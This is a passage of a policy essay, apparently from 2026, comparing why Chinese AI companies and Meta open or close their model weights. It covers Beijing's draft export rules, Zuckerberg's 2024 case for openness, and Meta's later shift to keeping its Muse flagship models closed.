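The draft would also ban outright the export of models trained on what the government classes as "core data", and of AI technology for generating malicious code. Officials could interpret these bans broadly. A very good coding model can write malware if its safeguards fail, even though it isn't marketed for that purpose. If officials applied the malicious-code ban to such models, a leading company might be unable to publish its flagship model, or might have to remove far more of its hacking ability than Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro.

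### What praise for openness is worth

Official approval also makes it harder to tell what an AI executive thinks about openness. Suppose that, out of 200 executives, 100 are committed to openness and would keep publishing their models if it became costly, while the other 100 would stop. Before the government takes a side, 90 of the committed executives and 30 of the others praise openness in public, so an executive who praises it has a 75% chance of being committed (90 out of 120). After the president endorses openness, perhaps 95 of the committed executives and 85 of the others praise it. The chance then falls to 53% (95 out of 180), barely above the 50% a listener would assume without hearing the praise.

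The percentages are invented, but they are some reason to give more weight to what leaders said before openness became so closely tied to national policy. When Liang Wenfeng explained his reasons in 2023 and 2024, Chinese executives could still argue for or against open models. Robin Li, for example, told Baidu's staff that they were less efficient. Liang took no political risk, since openness had been in the government's plan since 2017, but he didn't gain much politically either. When Zhou Jingren of Alibaba Cloud spoke against monopoly on state television in January 2026, he had strong reason to do so whatever he believed.

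What companies do is better evidence, because publishing a strong model can cost them sales and the government doesn't force them to. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max four months after Xi's speech. But a release can also earn official approval. DigiChina described the launch of K3, just before the conference opened, as "seemingly coordinated", and a start-up gains a lot by giving the president a Chinese success to point to in his speech. K3's release is therefore weaker evidence of what Moonshot would do if Beijing were indifferent to openness.

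Government policy can also give a company an excuse to close a model. Alibaba more likely withheld Qwen4-Max for commercial reasons than because officials asked it to. Officials might have made such a request, since Alibaba took part in the talks, but Moonshot had published a model of similar strength twelve days earlier, and the draft provided for automatic approval of open releases.

In their interviews, earnings calls and filings, the leaders of these companies mostly discussed openness as though the decision were theirs. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open, but did not tell them what he would do if officials forbade it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu did not respond when Reuters asked about the July talks, and DeepSeek and MiniMax did not immediately reply when it asked about their registration in October.

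Their silence is weak evidence of their intentions, and a promise to obey would be too, because an executive in China could hardly announce that the company would defy the government. It would be more useful to know what the companies asked the Commerce Ministry to change before comments closed on 15 November. If a company argued privately for the right to publish its strongest model, that would show it wanted more than the government's approval.

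## Meta: similar reasons given in the United States, and what followed

Beijing can overrule Chinese executives, so it is hard to know what they would do if the choice were theirs alone. Meta is easier to judge because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, still controls it. In July 2024 he published a long argument for open models, in which he gave several of the same reasons as the Chinese leaders. Meta has since kept its best models closed.

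### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

The letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", came out on 23 July 2024, the day Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system, which started out behind the closed versions of Unix and overtook them because so many companies and programmers worked on it.

Zuckerberg also explained how releasing Llama openly would serve Meta's own interests. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and he did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. To be a reliable alternative, Llama needed software tools, chips tuned to run it and cheaper ways of serving it, and he thought these would appear only if other companies used it too. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them.

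Zuckerberg also thought Meta had little to lose. He wrote that, unlike at OpenAI, "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so a free Llama would not reduce Meta's revenue. He expected AI to remain so competitive that publishing any one model would give away only a small advantage. Liang Wenfeng told Waves the same month that secrecy protects a company only temporarily. Zuckerberg added that open models should be safer, because more people can examine them.

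Zuckerberg also expected Llama to become the most advanced model in the industry from 2025, whereas Liang and most of the other Chinese leaders gave their reasons while expecting to stay behind for some time.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Llama did not take the lead. Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls the Llama family's reception among users and in independent rankings "middling". After the Llama 4 release, Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

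Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025 that the benefits of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) should be shared as broadly as possible. But he added that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

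Meta released no new model for the rest of that year. Since then it has kept every flagship closed at launch.

| Launch | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Published 15 October 2026 as Muse Spark Open |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights | Published at launch, Apache 2.0 |
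| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |

Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model when Meta released its weights. On 10 August Meta said it would open the weights within a few weeks, but it took 66 days (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). In the meantime Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and declined to say whether it would open that model (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Three days before releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it also launched Muse Wonder, which it describes as the first of its "most capable models" (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

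Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) correctly ranks the model first among American open-weight models, but Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, puts it about level with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and behind Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. He ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks, and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

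Meta has also tightened its terms. The Llama 3.1 licence required Meta's permission only for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which few besides the largest technology companies had. Lambert reports that under the Muse Spark Open licence, a company needs a separate agreement to deploy the model if its whole business brings in more than $20 million a month. That threshold is twelve times Kimi K3's, but K3's applies only to businesses that sell access to models. Both licences allow internal use.

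### Meta's changing explanation

Wang first attributed the change to safety risks. He told Bloomberg that Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, especially the risk that someone could use it to make biological weapons, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He said other developers were running into the same problem.

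The danger may well have been real, but it can't fully explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Six months after launching it, Meta published the weights of a later version, which it had given extra safety training and judged to meet the company's thresholds for release. So if risk kept Muse Spark closed, Meta reduced that risk fairly quickly. Eight months before Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg had also announced that Meta would be careful.

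Zuckerberg gave a different explanation in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the new division was "up and running". This suggests the closed period was a side effect of Meta rebuilding its AI research. That might explain Muse Spark, but not Muse Wonder, which Meta closed two months after the rebuilding was supposedly done.

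In October, Wang said that Meta usually doesn't open its strongest models, for reasons of both safety and capability, though it intends to keep opening good ones. Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026) reports the reasons this way in Chinese, while *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) gives them as "security and performance". By "capability", Wang probably meant that the strongest model is too valuable to give away, but he may only have meant that stronger models are more dangerous. Either way, Meta's policy is close to Alibaba's usual practice, and Wang stated it more plainly than anyone at Alibaba has.

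### Which conditions changed

Most of Zuckerberg's reasons have a Chinese counterpart, though some match only loosely.

| Zuckerberg's reason in 2024 | Closest Chinese counterpart | What changed at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Meta doesn't live by selling model access | Tsai: Alibaba earns its money from cloud computing | Cost: Meta now sells access too |
| Openness prevents dependence on a rival's platform | Liang and Zhou: a few companies should not control AI | Competitive position: Meta has a strong model of its own |
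| Outside developers improve the product | Zhou on outside developers, Yang on chip makers | Competitive position: a weaker open model is now enough |
| Publishing gives away only a small advantage | Liang: secrecy protects a company only temporarily | Leadership: Zuckerberg now puts a high value on a short lead |
| Open models are safer | None of the five leaders relied on this | Risk: Meta's own tests raised alarms |

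Publishing its models would probably cost Meta only a little more now than it did before. Meta now runs its own API and sells subscriptions to a programming tool, Muse Code, and third-party hosts could take some of that income if Meta published Muse Wonder. But advertising still pays for most of what Meta does, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can use that money to subsidise its models. Selling access may also have been more a result of closing the models than a cause, since Meta first offered selected partners an API when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

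Meta has kept its prices low. When it launched Muse Spark 1.1, Zuckerberg called other developers' pricing "very extreme", with "very high margins". Liang treated low prices and open weights as two parts of the same restraint, but Meta adopted low prices without open weights.

Meta's pricing also shows a disadvantage of openness that Zuckerberg did not mention in 2024. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* reports that customers pay far less if they let Meta train future models on their prompts and the answers. The discounts listed in the report imply an ordinary price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while customers who share data pay $0.10 and $0.20. For a million tokens each way, the bill falls from $5.50 to $0.30, so Meta is willing to give up as much as $5.20 for the data. It gets none of this data when people run downloaded weights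 on their own machines. Yang Zhilin had already seen this disadvantage in Stable Diffusion.

Zuckerberg's view of a short lead changed most clearly. In 2024 he had treated fast copying as a reason not to guard an advantage. In the August essay he still wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, but he now treated this as a reason to protect a small advantage, arguing that people always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was writing about competition between countries and objecting to rules that would delay American releases. But if customers always want the best model, two months are valuable to a company too, and this objection also applies to Liang's argument.

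Meta can now use Muse Wonder to avoid depending on a rival's platform, whether or not anyone else can download it. Zuckerberg needed other companies to adopt Llama partly so that a healthy set of tools would develop around it. Meta can get much of that benefit from its weaker models. It worked with Apple to make Muse Spark Open run on two desktop computers, and the model came with optimisations for AMD, Intel and Nvidia chips. So a company can get help from chip makers, as Yang hopes to, while holding back its best model.

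The risks have changed for everyone who builds strong models, and European law also weakens the incentive to open-source them. Kitson notes that the EU's AI Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose a systemic risk. Developers therefore lose this benefit as their models near the frontier. The same rule applies to Chinese companies that offer models in Europe.

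### What Zuckerberg wants from Washington

Zuckerberg still argues for open models, writing in August that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI and that American rules made this harder. He claimed that US developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign developers do. He also defended distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, after the Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports this as an attack on restrictions that benefit "foreign labs".

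If the government blocked Chinese open models, he wrote, it would only give Americans worse AI and put more power in fewer hands. But he wanted to keep export controls on chips, which are one reason publishing models suits companies such as Moonshot.

However, removing these barriers would not much reduce what Meta loses by giving away a leading model. More freedom over training data would improve its closed models just as much as its open ones. Looser rules on distillation might favour openness a little, because hiding a model's weights protects a company less if competitors may train on the model's answers. But Meta does not fully give others that freedom. According to Lambert, the conditions in the Muse Spark Open licence also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train on them.

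Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But he said only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it designed, even fully open ones (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In the same essay, Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous outcome would be leading developers training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". Kitson contrasts similar remarks on a podcast with Meta's decision to close Muse Wonder. The remarks and the decision are in some tension, but Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, so it isn't keeping the model for itself. Zuckerberg now mostly promises to make AI cheap and widely available, which a company can do without publishing weights.

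Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to check each release against them. That is more formal oversight than Liang has described at DeepSeek. But the directors can only decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the arrangement does not require Meta to publish its weights.

### How far the comparison goes

Meta is only one company, and it closed its models because its open ones had fallen behind, not because it had reached the frontier. When it launched Muse Spark, an unnamed executive told Bloomberg that the model was not yet as capable as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in every area, according to Capital Brief. Baidu was also behind when it changed course, but it went from closed to open. Both companies may have dropped a failing strategy and copied the competitors who were beating them. If so, a Chinese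 company whose open models stopped attracting users might close them long before it took the lead.

New management may have mattered too. Wang arrived from outside, rebuilt Meta's AI work and had no history of defending Llama. But Zuckerberg had the final say both times, so new management can't fully explain the change.

Muse Wonder is the better test, because Meta closed it when it was near the frontier. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. When that model launched in October, Willison reported that it was second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on one index. The two companies' circumstances probably explain much of the difference between their decisions. Meta trained Muse Wonder in a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and it can offer the model to billions of people through its own apps. Moonshot was short of machines, so it lost fewer sales by letting others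 run its model.

Zixuan Li of Zhipu called openness necessary because customers have to be persuaded to trust a Chinese API. Zuckerberg also had no equivalent reason to release Meta's models openly. Lambert adds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. Meta can therefore hold back its best model and still expect many developers to adopt a weaker one, while a Chinese company may have to release a better one to win the same users.
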